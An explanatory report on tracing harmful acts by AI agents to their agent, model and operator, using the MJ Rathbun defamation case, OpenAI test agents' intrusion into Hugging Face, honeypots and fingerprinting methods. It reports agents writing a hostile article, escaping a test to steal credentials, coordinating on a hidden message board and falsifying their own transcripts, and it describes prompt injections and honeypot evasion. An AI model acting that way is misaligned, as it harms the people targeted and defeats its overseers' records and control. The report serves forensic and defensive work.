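# Tracing harmful acts by AI agents to the agent, the model and the operator

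## What has to be established to trace a harmful act to an agent, a model and an operator?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can send messages, browse websites, execute code and call online services with little supervision. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and sets its task. When an agent does harm, the people affected usually see the act but not the operator. Attribution means tracing a harmful act to its source. If it succeeds, it produces a reasoned finding, with a stated degree of confidence, that a given agent, model or operator was behind the act. Police and security firms have long attributed crimes and intrusions to people, but when an agent is involved, software from several companies stands between the person and the act, and each company keeps its own records or none.

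In an invented case, Maria Keller, who runs a bicycle shop, receives an email demanding that she settle a disputed invoice of 900 euros by Friday. The writer threatens to send her customers an account of her divorce if she doesn't pay. The email came from a free webmail address she has never seen before. An agent wrote and sent it while carrying out a task that somebody had given it.

### From the email to a person

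An investigator must first show that the message came from the mailbox, or sending account, in its sender line and that nobody has altered it since. The investigator must then show that a running agent, not a person, was using the mailbox. An agent needs a harness, the software around the model that holds its instructions, memory and tools and carries out the actions in the model's output. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people install on their own machines, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, are both harnesses. The harness passes text to a model and gets back the next step, which might be a search for Keller's name or the email itself.

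Few operators of capable agents run the model themselves. The default, according to Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, is to call it through a provider, a company that hosts the model and serves it to account holders over the internet. The provider books every call to a provider account. Last comes the person who opened that account, or whoever was using it that morning. (An operator with the right hardware can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and then there is no provider to ask.)

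That makes seven things to establish, with six steps between them, and no step follows from the one before.

A threat sent from a mailbox does not show that an agent was using the mailbox. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent under the name MJ Rathbun published a hostile article of about 1,100 words on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib, who had rejected its code. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a later post on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, puts the odds at 5% that no agent was involved and a human wrote the article or prompted a chatbot to write it. This is one man's judgement, but he had some reason to keep the possibility open, because an early study from Tsinghua University had estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents. He concedes that it is unclear whether that figure includes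 people who merely prompted their agents.

An agent can also use more than one model. MJ Rathbun's operator, who came forward anonymously in mid-February, claimed to have switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports the same switching but relies on the same unverified statement. If the statement is true, an investigator who identified the model behind the hostile article would still not know which model wrote the agent's next comment, or which provider to ask about it.

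The reverse is more common, with one model serving many operators. OpenAI (2025) reported that 4 million developers had built with its products and that its API, the interface through which programs call its models, handled 6 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute. These figures date from October 2025 and the first is a running total, so neither measures how many agents were at work at any one moment. Still, knowing that a given OpenAI model wrote Keller's email would reveal very little about who sent it. Chocron and colleagues make this point about two techniques that can sometimes identify a model. One is watermarking, in which the provider places a statistical signal in generated text, and the other is fingerprinting, which infers the model from its style or its answers to chosen questions. Both lead at best to a model, which thousands of accounts may share. With an open-weight model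 they may not even lead to a provider, since several companies can host the same one.

An error at the last step, from the provider account to the person, can put an innocent person under suspicion. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined an OpenClaw installation file by file and found the agent's provider credentials in a file on the operator's disk. These may include an API key, a string that a program sends with each call to identify the account to be charged. Gruber and Hilgert report no theft, but someone who copies the file can presumably make calls that the provider charges to the key's owner. An investigator tracing Keller's threat might then arrive at a dentist in another city whose key had been copied. Even if no key was copied, the account may belong to a firm where forty employees use it, in which case the account alone doesn't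 show which of them was responsible.

These doubts compound. If the investigator holds each of the six steps with 95% confidence and the errors are independent, confidence in the whole chain is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Real errors are seldom independent, and the investigator can sometimes skip steps. For example, account linkage, which connects accounts, addresses, payments and devices to each other and to a person, might lead from the mailbox to a payment card without identifying the model. That would show who controls the mailbox, but not whether that person's agent wrote the threat.

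### Who holds the evidence

The records that would settle Keller's case exist, or existed for a while, but no single party outside the operator's premises has them all. A session is a continuous run of model calls that are grouped together in the records of a provider or a harness.

| Party | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keller | The email, its headers, the time of arrival | Any trace of the model, the session or the provider account |
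| The webmail service | Sign-up details, logins, the sent message | The model calls that produced the text |
| The model provider | The text that went into the model and came out, with time, session and account | The sending of the email, and events on the operator's machine |
| The operator's machine | Possibly the instructions, the model's replies and the command that sent the email | Independence from the suspect, who can edit or erase the files |

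Chocron and colleagues, who write "vendor" for provider, describe formally what the provider can record. For each model call, the provider receives an input x_in, returns an output x_out and associates the call with an account a. It keeps a log of inputs, outputs, timestamps, session identifiers and accounts for a limited time. It observes only what crosses its own interface. In Keller's case, the log may well contain the wording of the threat, and even the model's request that the harness send it, because that request is also output text. The log does not show whether the harness carried out the request, or whether a person rewrote the message before it was sent. Keller also cannot tell from the email which provider's log to search.

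The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, followed this pattern on a large scale. According to Chocron and colleagues, Hugging Face detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure, contained it and began to reconstruct what the agent had done. OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity inside an evaluation of its own agents. Nobody knew that the attack and the anomaly were the same event until the two investigations converged. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the provider from the attack traffic and ask it to intervene. A bicycle shop would be in a weaker position than these two technology companies, which both had their own investigators looking into the activity.

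The operator's machine is the one place where the two halves may be found together. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw's session transcripts contain the user's messages, the model's replies, each tool call with its arguments and result, and any mid-session change of model. With such a transcript, an investigator could trace Keller's email from the instruction to the send command. But relying on it is somewhat circular, because investigators must know whose machine it is before they can seize it. The files also come from the party under suspicion. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) treat this as the central difficulty in *HANSARD*, a proposed design for keeping trustworthy records of multi-agent systems: "the record is produced by the suspects". They expect the evidence in a realistic incident to be spread across more parties than in Keller's case: a model provider, the maker of the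 software that coordinates the agents, a tool provider and the deployer.

The division between provider and operator depends on how people currently deploy agents, so it can change. The Dots assistants that OpenAI presented at the end of September 2026 come with their own cloud computer, browser and working environment, according to *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), a summary of the launch by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. A company that hosts both the model and the computer on which the agent acts may hold records of the act as well as of the calls to the model. This is an inference from the product's design, which does not establish how much OpenAI retains.

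### A definition, and the problem of numbers

Chocron and colleagues claim to be the first to treat this as a security problem in its own right, which they call agent attribution. They define it as determining, from an observed interaction that an AI agent produced, "the operator responsible for deploying the agent".

The definition names the operator, but the proposed method identifies only the session and the provider account behind the interaction. An authorised body plants distinctive content, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the provider then searches its logs for that content. The paper assumes that the operator holds the account, so finding the account also identifies the operator. In practice, a key may be stolen or a company account shared, so the account is a strong lead to the person but further proof is needed. The method also assumes a provider, so it does not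 cover agents whose operators run the model on their own infrastructure.

Chocron and colleagues regard existing methods as sufficient for tracing a single incident. They acknowledge that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people, since agents act through many of the same accounts, networks and communication services and leave much of the same metadata. Investigators can combine platform records, server logs, payment trails and legal orders to trace an offence to the operator. A new method is needed because these investigations are hard to repeat at scale. Each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, with its own permissions and delays, while one operator can run many agents at once and one task can open many sessions.

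Their evidence for a coming overload is indirect. They cite a 263% rise in submissions to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities between 2020 and 2025. The US standards institute NIST, which adds technical detail to the entries, processed nearly 42,000 of them in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell further behind. They also cite a projection by the market research firm Gartner that 40% of enterprise applications will include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. The vulnerability figures are an analogy and Gartner's projection is a forecast of adoption, so neither measures harmful acts by agents. The argument from arithmetic is still persuasive, because investigating an agent takes far more attention than operating one.

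The claim that ordinary investigation is enough for one case at a time is more doubtful than they suggest, because it assumes that the victim can get someone to open an investigation. Shambaugh had a public record of the agent's work on the code-sharing site GitHub and the skill to analyse it, but he found only a few clues to the operator's location and demographic, which he chose not to publish. The operator came forward voluntarily but anonymously.

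### Deployment, cause and liability

Suppose the investigator succeeds and Keller learns that a Mr Brandt deployed the agent. She will also want to know why it threatened her and whether he has to answer for it. People often confuse these questions with the question of who deployed the agent, but a good answer to one can be a poor answer to another.

Liability is the easiest to set apart, since it depends on law as well as on facts. Sardianos and colleagues note that the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have eased the burden on claimants through a rebuttable presumption of causation. The withdrawal changed some claimants' prospects without changing anything about the agents. The facts can also leave responsibility unclear. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a chain of accountability from the developer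 who trained the model, through the operator who configured it and the user who made a request, to the agent, its tools and the final action. Knowing that Brandt deployed the agent identifies only one link in this chain. After 30 steps of reasoning and 12 tool calls, no link is obviously the responsible one, and the survey warns that attackers can design an operation to spread responsibility in this way.

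The cause of the threat is harder to separate from the identity of the deployer. Brandt may have ordered the threat, or he may equally have told the agent to recover unpaid invoices and left it to find out what works. The deployer is the same in both cases. Chocron and colleagues describe a case similar to the second, in which an agent instructed to reduce cancellations discovers the effect of guilt-laden messages and escalates to harassment. Shambaugh was able to assess the cause without knowing who the operator was. He gave a 75% probability that the agent had written the article without instruction or approval, and 20% that the operator had directed it.

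The deployer is sometimes easier to identify than the cause. Suppose Brandt runs three interchangeable agents, any of which would have sent the threatening email if the other two had not. Removing any one agent would not stop the threat, so by the usual test, which is whether the harm would have happened without the agent, none of the three caused it. Sardianos and colleagues call the deliberate use of this arrangement "attribution laundering". They propose rerunning the recorded events with agents removed singly and together, and reporting cause, responsibility and accountability separately. They would let an investigator name a responsible party only with a supported causal claim and corroboration from independent witnesses in separate organisations. Nobody has yet tested this design. Its standard of proof suits a finding of accountability, but a provider's account records might be enough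 to show who deployed the three agents.

If an outsider took control of the agent, what caused the act changes the answer to who was behind it. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text in something the agent reads so that the agent follows the outsider's instructions instead of its operator's. If Brandt's agent read such text on a web page while looking into Keller's invoice, every link from the email to Brandt may be sound, but the person who wanted Keller threatened is whoever planted the text.

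## What can victims and platforms find out from what they see?

An investigation starts with what the victim and the platform have: the message or the damage, the accounts involved, the times and the network addresses. In 2026 two victims published this evidence in unusual detail. Scott Shambaugh, the Matplotlib maintainer, studied the activity of MJ Rathbun, the agent that had published an article attacking him in February. Hugging Face recovered a record of thousands of an intruder's actions in July. Neither found the operator by analysis alone. Someone wrote to Shambaugh anonymously, claiming to be the agent's operator, and Hugging Face learned who its intruder's operator was when OpenAI, which was investigating a different alarm, contacted it about some credentials.

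### MJ Rathbun: one agent with a public record

Shambaugh had more to work with than most victims because the agent kept a blog and used a GitHub account, crabby-rathbun, with public code submissions and comments. A few days after the article appeared, he asked readers of The Shamblog for statistics on the account's activity. Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet that showed how to extract the data, and Shambaugh used the method to build a fuller set. The Shamblog reports a continuous 59-hour block of activity, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, at regular intervals day and night. The article appeared 8 hours into the block.

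Nobody types at regular intervals for two and a half days, so the timing is strong evidence against a lone human posing as a bot. Shambaugh also took it as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time, but timing can't establish that. The GitHub record contains only the agent's outputs, not its inputs. If an operator had sent the agent one angry sentence during the seventh hour and done nothing else, the pattern would have been the same.

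The activity record thus supports Shambaugh's estimate that there was probably an agent involved. It does little to show whether the agent acted alone or under orders, because it would have kept going through the night in either case.

Shambaugh based that choice partly on a plausible mechanism. OpenClaw, the agent's harness, keeps a description of the agent's character in a file called SOUL.md. The default version includes advice such as "have opinions" and "be resourceful before asking", and the agent can rewrite the file while it runs. If the operator had added that the agent was a specialist in scientific code, Shambaugh suggested, the model might have treated his rejection as an attack on that role, and an indignant article as a resourceful reply. He presented this only as a possibility. The operator might just as well have written an instruction to retaliate into the same file. Earlier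 versions of SOUL.md could help settle the question, but they were presumably on the operator's machine, and Shambaugh could only ask for them publicly.

Investigators of human intruders often look at when a suspect is active, which can suggest a time zone. Shambaugh tried this with Rathbun, but it failed because much of Rathbun's activity consisted of replies to other people, so its timing seemed to follow the habits of GitHub's American users. The same will happen with any agent that mostly replies to others.

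The textual clues were weaker still. Shambaugh thought it was obvious that an AI had generated and uploaded the article, but style is poor evidence of which model it was. Readers of his blog traced the agent's name to Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans. One thought this might point to a human behind the account. Another replied that it would be stranger for an OpenClaw agent to have no crab or lobster reference. The agent left a comment saying that its operator had told it, after the incident, to stop wasting tokens on arguments with maintainers. But it had also claimed to have deployed itself and given itself this guidance. Shambaugh rightly advised against putting much weight on the comment, since a model can generate a statement about its operator whether or not it is true. Even if the comment were accurate, it would show only that the operator knew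 about the article afterwards.

By then bystanders had also begun to contaminate the record. Kim Bruning, a commenter on the blog, reported that people had filled the agent's pages with prompt injections and a string that makes Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue. Shambaugh had noticed that chatbots often stopped when he asked them to research the case. He blamed their safety filters, but Bruning thought the planted string was the more likely cause. Either way, anything the agent did after it became famous may have been a reaction to bystanders. It therefore helps investigators to copy the record early and trust its oldest part most.

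Shambaugh also devised a test for anyone who claimed to own the agent. The claimant was to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of Rathbun's accounts, to prove control of the account without revealing a name. The test is sensible, but someone with a stolen password would pass it, and a stranger might pass it by leaving a comment that induced the agent to post the key. Control of the account in late February also does not show who ordered an article some days earlier.

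If the operator switched between providers, as the anonymous statement claims, each provider had only part of the agent's activity on record, and even a cooperative one might have had no record of the article. The public evidence has not established the operator's name, which model wrote the article, or whether the operator ordered it, approved it or left the agent unsupervised.

### Hugging Face: thousands of actions and no culprit

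Hugging Face had a far more detailed record. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets. The attacker then ran its own code on one of the company's machines, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security signals, flagged the compromise. Staff then used analysis agents to examine a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and reconstructed the attack in hours, a task that would usually have taken days.

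Commercial providers' safeguards blocked the analysis because the logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran the analysis on its own hardware with the open-weight model GLM-5.2. A smaller victim might have been stuck at this point, as Shambaugh was with his chatbots.

The disclosure described the attack in detail but did not identify who was responsible. Hugging Face had concluded that the attacker used an autonomous agent system, apparently built on a harness for security research. The system worked from many short-lived sandboxes (isolated environments for running code) and passed commands through public services. The company did not know which model the system used. It suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards the attacker had defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model, and neither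 was correct. Its guess about the harness was closer, since the agents were taking a test of hacking ability.

On 27 July the company followed this with a technical timeline by Hugo Larcher, Adrien Carreira and two colleagues. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, it covers about 17,600 recovered actions in some 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face recovered so many by reconstructing them from the agent's own logs, which were on a code sandbox the agent had used, according to a passage that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

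This was a lucky find, and few victims will see their attacker in such detail. A victim's servers record the requests that reach them, but an intruder's working logs also contain the commands it ran elsewhere and its failed attempts. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, and Carreira observed that the agent issued destructive commands to the company's cloud services only in a mode that simulates their effect. Yet Hugging Face already had records of more than 17,000 of these actions when it published its first disclosure, and it had not identified the attacker from them.

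### How the two investigations met

The answer came from the other side. OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) sets out the sequence.

| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 | An intruder attacks; the company cuts off its access on the 13th | Agents in a hacking test reach the internet through an internal package server |
| 16 | Publishes its disclosure | |
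| 17 | Receives OpenAI's enquiry | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 | | Receives an alert at 12:03 UTC about unusual activity on the package server; starts to stop the test at 17:37 |
| 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had stored outside the company, and gets in touch |
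| 21 | | Discloses its role publicly |

The two companies were thus in contact on 17 July, but neither suspected the connection. The alert two days later did not reveal it either. It concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, activity that the company describes as separate from the events at Hugging Face.

The link emerged when OpenAI's investigators examined a file that agents in an earlier run had placed on the storage platform of another company, which the report calls Organization 1. The file led them to a single account there, which the agents had used to store stolen data and attack tools. The files preserved from the account included Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI passed these on, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also come across the same Organization 1 account and the hostname of OpenAI's package server in its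 investigation.

These matches differ in strength. Public credentials can match by coincidence, and the agents had found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a dataset that anyone could download, so another intruder could have found the same ones. Credentials from inside Hugging Face's production systems, which the agents also took, would be much better evidence. OpenAI does not specify which kind the two matching credentials were, and it concludes only that the match made it possible that both companies were investigating the same incident. The hostname points directly to OpenAI, but an outsider might have taken over the server and used it as a relay. The storage account is stronger evidence, because OpenAI had found it by tracing its own agents. All three matches together are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

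Hugging Face therefore had OpenAI's hostname somewhere in its evidence. Earlier, on 10 July, agents had tried to open accounts and gain access to datasets, and Hugging Face had rejected some of them as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. It is unclear from the published accounts when Hugging Face's staff noticed either trace. Neither would have looked alarming by itself, since OpenAI was a customer and its machines had ordinary reasons to connect. The hostname became meaningful only because a second company had its own evidence and was willing to ask.

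### Which agents, and which model?

OpenAI now knew that it was the operator. Identifying which of its agents had carried out the attack was harder, because it had launched tens of thousands of them and many had used the same means of access.

The package server ran Artifactory, a program that supplied the agents with software. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads logged in to it with one shared credential. If thousands of agents use one login, the server's record of that login shows that one of them acted but not which. OpenAI withdrew the credential on 5 and 6 July and rebuilt the server. The agents then found ways to use the server anonymously, so investigators still could not tell from its records which agent had acted.

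The stolen tokens caused the same problem at Hugging Face. The agents had improvised a message board inside Artifactory by creating folders whose names were messages, and on 10 July one of them posted the 14 tokens there. Any agent that read the board could then act as any of the 14 users, so Hugging Face's records could show several agents as one user or one agent as several users.

On the board, the agents used names they had chosen, such as PHASEONE10841 and JAN183411. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that tests AI models, and two of its staff worked at OpenAI for six days in all with a colleague from Redwood Research. At first the three investigators were unsure whether each name belonged to one agent, and they took "PHASEONE" for a stage in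 a project. Nothing prevented an agent from posting under another's name, and on 13 July one admitted that it had done so by accident. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. METR counted 19 agents that published keys, and 429 signed messages. These signatures can show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but they can't identify which running process held it.

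METR identified the agents from transcripts instead. Each transcript contains the actions and reasoning of one agent run, so METR no longer needed the names. OpenAI searched the transcripts of the hacking test for the message board's location and found 1,196 that mentioned it between 7 and 13 July. Together with an earlier, overlapping selection, METR had about 1,300 transcripts. It had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read them all and flag every agent that had attacked Hugging Face or done something clearly instrumental to the attack, such as searching the internet for exposed credentials. The model flagged about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had used the board.

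This figure is unreliable if transcripts are missing, so METR checked for gaps. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 and a probable author for six more, and concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. That slightly overstates the result, because 99 matches in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true share of just under 95%. METR had earlier run the same check on its first selection of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by looking for signs of the intrusion. Of 15 messages about Hugging Face, it could trace only three to an author. OpenAI later put the coverage of that selection at roughly 30%, so a count based on it would have missed most of the participants.

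The figure of 700 has other weaknesses. It includes agents that may have only looked for credentials. METR could check only a little of the classification by hand, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models in the attack. METR did not catch it lying but could not rule it out. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, also contain falsified steps, because agents had tampered with the software that carried out their commands. One transcript shows a harmless command when a different one ran. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. The figure is therefore more reliable as an indication of scale than as a count. Even the scale was hard to see from the outside, and Hugging Face's technical timeline still referred to "the agent" in the singular.

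METR estimates that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose public version many customers use. According to OpenAI, agents on the research model found the main route into Hugging Face. An agent on GPT-5.6 Sol then reproduced one of their exploits and ran code on a different production machine, while others copied rows from private datasets. Hugging Face would have seen the same method twice, with no sign that the model had changed. An investigator can attribute a particular action to one model, but has to attribute the intrusion as a whole to both.

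This made no difference to identifying the operator, since OpenAI ran both models. But if agents from two companies had communicated on such a board, one might have found the weakness and the other used it. The victim would then have to look for two operators with evidence of only one in its logs.

### What a platform's records can show

Most victims depend on a platform, such as a webmail service, a code-sharing site or a hosting company, for any information beyond the message itself. The two cases give some idea of what such platforms' records contain.

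Registration data help if the operator or the agent opened the account. GitHub presumably holds an email address and a login history for crabby-rathbun, while Shambaugh worked from public information. At Hugging Face, registration data would have misled investigators by leading them to the 14 real users whose leaked tokens the agents had used. OpenAI told METR that it had seen no agent succeed in creating an account there. Earlier, in May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI workload had used exposed tokens to set up a web relay on Hugging Face's own hosting service.

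A network address identifies the last machine in a chain. The agents reached Hugging Face through a website screenshot service, a service for testing web requests, and a sandbox that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. They later connected this sandbox to Hugging Face's private network, so some of their traffic came from inside. To trace the traffic back past each relay, an investigator needs records from the company that runs it, which may not have kept any. Still, a single lapse by the attackers can reveal their origin, and in this case the evidence included OpenAI's hostname.

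Timing can show that software carried out the actions. The 17,600 recovered actions took place in under 108 hours, an average of one every 22 seconds. But simple scripts have attacked servers this fast for decades, so a high rate rules out a person typing but doesn't show that a language model was involved. Times may be more useful for comparing different parties' records. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because an outside process ended their runs, according to METR. A victim that noticed such a drop could ask a provider which jobs ended at that minute, but this would help only if the victim already had some idea which provider to ask.

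Reused infrastructure finally connected the two investigations. The agents had kept returning to the same Organization 1 account between 9 and 13 July, presumably because it worked. Security analysts commonly treat a shared server or tool as a sign that two attacks come from the same source. This inference needs more care with agents, because they leave tools where others can find them. Earlier agents had left, in Artifactory's stored files, the means to forge administrator access. On 19 July, agents running a third OpenAI model found these tools and used them to take control of the server again. These agents had the same operator as the earlier ones but ran a different model.

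### Tests that separate agents from people

None of these records directly shows whether a language model is making the decisions, so some researchers have built traps to find out. A honeypot is a decoy computer that looks vulnerable and has no legitimate users, so anyone who logs in is probably an attacker. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, adapted one to detect agents. They hid prompt injections in Cowrie, an open-source decoy that imitates a server with remote login, including in files that a visitor might open.

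The honeypot plants a message to divert the visitor from its task and get it to do something extra. If that works, it sends another message asking the visitor to reveal its original instructions. It also measures how quickly the visitor responds. Reworr and Volkov assume that ordinary attack software cannot answer a question meant for a human, and that humans cannot answer as fast as a language model. So a visitor that answers sensibly is probably an agent if it answers quickly and probably a person if it answers slowly. A visitor that ignores the question is probably a script.

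Testing for both speed and comprehension works better than testing for either alone, because speed alone would flag every script and comprehension alone would flag every curious human. Both tests can fail, though. A model that reasons for several minutes before each step may look like a person. An agent that ignores the planted message looks like a script, and this is becoming more common. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a review of the field, developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist the kind of injection these honeypots rely on. This resistance protects honest users, but it also makes hostile agents harder to detect.

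Agents can also recognise honeypots. *Say Shibboleth* cites Rouxii, an agent that probes systems for weaknesses, which correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed the signs to look for, and in 19% when it did not. Those instructions take up one paragraph, which any operator can copy. Other researchers have let attacking agents skip any machine they suspect of being a decoy. So the number of agents that a honeypot catches is at best a lower limit, and most of those caught probably have operators who took few precautions.

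Even a successful test usually shows what kind of visitor came but not who sent it. Asking the agent for its instructions may reveal something about the sender, because an operator's instructions may contain a name, a target or a purpose. Many later designs have aims other than identifying the visitor. AgentTrap feeds an intruder consistent false responses to keep it busy and away from the real target. *Say Shibboleth* notes that neither AgentTrap nor the similar AgentSnare identifies the model or the harness. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) also aims to lure attackers into an isolated decoy.

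These tools suit a company with servers. Maria Keller, the shop owner who received the threatening email, can only reply to it. She could hide a question in her reply that a script would ignore and a person would find odd, and see whether the sender answers it. She could learn little from how fast the response arrives, because an agent may check its mailbox only once an hour. If the question were answered the way a language model would answer it, that would show that a model was handling the mailbox at that moment, but a person could still have written the threat and handed the correspondence to an agent afterwards.

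BlackSea, a design that *Say Shibboleth* also describes, goes much further towards identifying the operator. It places booby-trapped files in the honeypot. If the intruder takes and opens them, they run code on the intruder's machine and send back information about it. This could yield evidence that the victim's own logs don't contain. It may also be illegal in many countries, since the defender is running code on someone else's computer without permission. That computer might belong to another victim. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were working partly from a sandbox they had broken into, so files opened there would have sent back information about the sandbox, not the operator's own machine.

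## Can the text or behaviour show which model was used?

Neither Hugging Face nor Shambaugh could work out which model they were dealing with. Model fingerprinting is meant to identify a model from patterns already present in its writing or behaviour, so unlike watermarking it needs nothing from the provider. An investigator can do this passively, by comparing a text or a record of behaviour with samples from known models, or actively, by asking the agent chosen questions while it is still running.

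### Comparing a text with known models

Suppose the investigator in Maria Keller's case suspects that one of five models was used. In the passive method, the investigator gives all five the same few thousand prompts and labels each answer with the model that produced it. The investigator then trains a classifier, a program that learns which features of the answers go with which label. Given Keller's email, the classifier calculates a score for each model and picks the one with the highest score.

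Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, ran this procedure on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each, trained the classifier on 10,000 and tested it on the rest. It picked the right model for 97.1% of the test answers; random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The classifier identifies the model mostly from its choice of words. When the researchers shuffled the words of every answer into random order, accuracy fell only to 88.9%, but when they shuffled the letters it fell to 39.1%. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "such as", Claude favoured "according to" and "based on", and the models also differed in how often they used words like "the" and "and". The classifier weighs many such small differences in frequency, so a single "certainly" is very weak evidence of which model wrote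 a text. Layout alone was enough for the classifier to be right 73.1% of the time, when the researchers replaced the text with a placeholder and left only formatting such as headings, lists and bold type.

Closely related models are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Code may identify the model more reliably, which matters when an agent has broken into a system and left scripts behind. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, cites a classifier that distinguished programs written by closely related models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, with more than 97% accuracy.

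### Questioning a live agent

The obvious active method is to ask the agent what model it is. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found this unreliable. Few of the models tested could give their own name, and some gave a wrong one: SOLAR-10.7B answered that it was GPT-3, and Qwen2-7B named DeepMind. This usually happens because a developer has trained the model on the output of another developer's model. An operator can also put a false name in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any message.

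Pasquini and colleagues looked instead for questions whose answers vary a lot between models but little when one model runs under different instructions. They selected eight from about 50 candidates. They drew on types including questions about who created the model, harmful requests (to see how the model words its refusal), questions such as whether climate change is real, and sentences that mix several languages. A false answer helps identify the model as much as a true one does, if the model gives it consistently.

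The researchers put the eight questions to 42 model versions, each under 75 combinations of system prompt, sampling settings and surrounding software. They then trained a small neural network to identify the model from all eight question-and-answer pairs. To identify an unknown model, an investigator asks the same questions and passes the answers to the network. In tests with system prompts that had not appeared in its training, the network was right 95.3% of the time with eight questions and about 90% with three. It did worst on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, mainly because it confused that model with a version that another company had fine-tuned.

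A second version of LLMmap stores a numerical signature for each known model and looks for the closest match, so users can add new models without retraining the network. Accuracy was 91% for models used in training but 81.2% for models added afterwards. The lower figure is more relevant to an investigator, who will often deal with a recent release.

Keller could email the eight questions to the agent, but it may not answer them. Pasquini and colleagues tested simulated chat applications, not agents with a mailbox, a memory and a task to finish. An operator who knows the questions can also easily obstruct their tool. Accuracy fell by more than half when a filter replaced answers that revealed the model's name or refused harmful requests, although a different set of questions restored most of it. They also want users to get permission from the application's owner, which is a problem when the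 owner is the suspect.

The test also identifies only the model the agent is using when tested. This may not be the model behind an earlier act if the operator has switched models, as MJ Rathbun's operator claims to have done.

### Fingerprints in tool calls and clicks

Many agents write little prose for outsiders to read, so two papers from 2026 use their actions instead.

*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) asks an agent to pass an awkward string, such as an identifier with an invisible character in the middle, unchanged to one of its tools. Because models split text into tokens differently, some garble the string and the tool rejects it. The harness then returns the error to the model, and the way the model retries also helps to identify it. Llama-3-8B often cut the string short and failed again, while Llama-3-70B more often encoded the invisible character correctly. AgentTrace records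 the first result and the order of the repairs, then calculates which candidate model was most likely to produce that sequence.

The test covered GPT-4o and five open-weight models told to pose as GPT-4o. AgentTrace identified the model in 96.0% of trials with 50 strings, 92.8% with ten and 65.2% with one. The order of the repairs mattered, since counting each kind of repair without regard to order identified the model in only 77.0% of trials.

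Zhao and colleagues designed this for a customer who suspects that a service is secretly running a cheaper model than it advertises. Such a customer can see the tool calls and errors, has a list of candidate models, and knows that the harness hasn't changed. A victim seldom has any of this information. A company whose interface an agent calls might see malformed requests and retries, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a harness may hide these errors by correcting the model's output before sending it.

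A website owner could more easily use the passive method described in *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026). A small script on web pages recorded an agent's clicks, scrolling and key presses, and their timing, while the agent answered questions on Wikipedia or shopped on Amazon. A classifier then assigned each session to one of 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Its average F1 over the models was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the task. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the classifier misses a model's sessions or assigns other models' sessions to that model. The 96% in the paper's summary is the result for the most recognisable model on one task.

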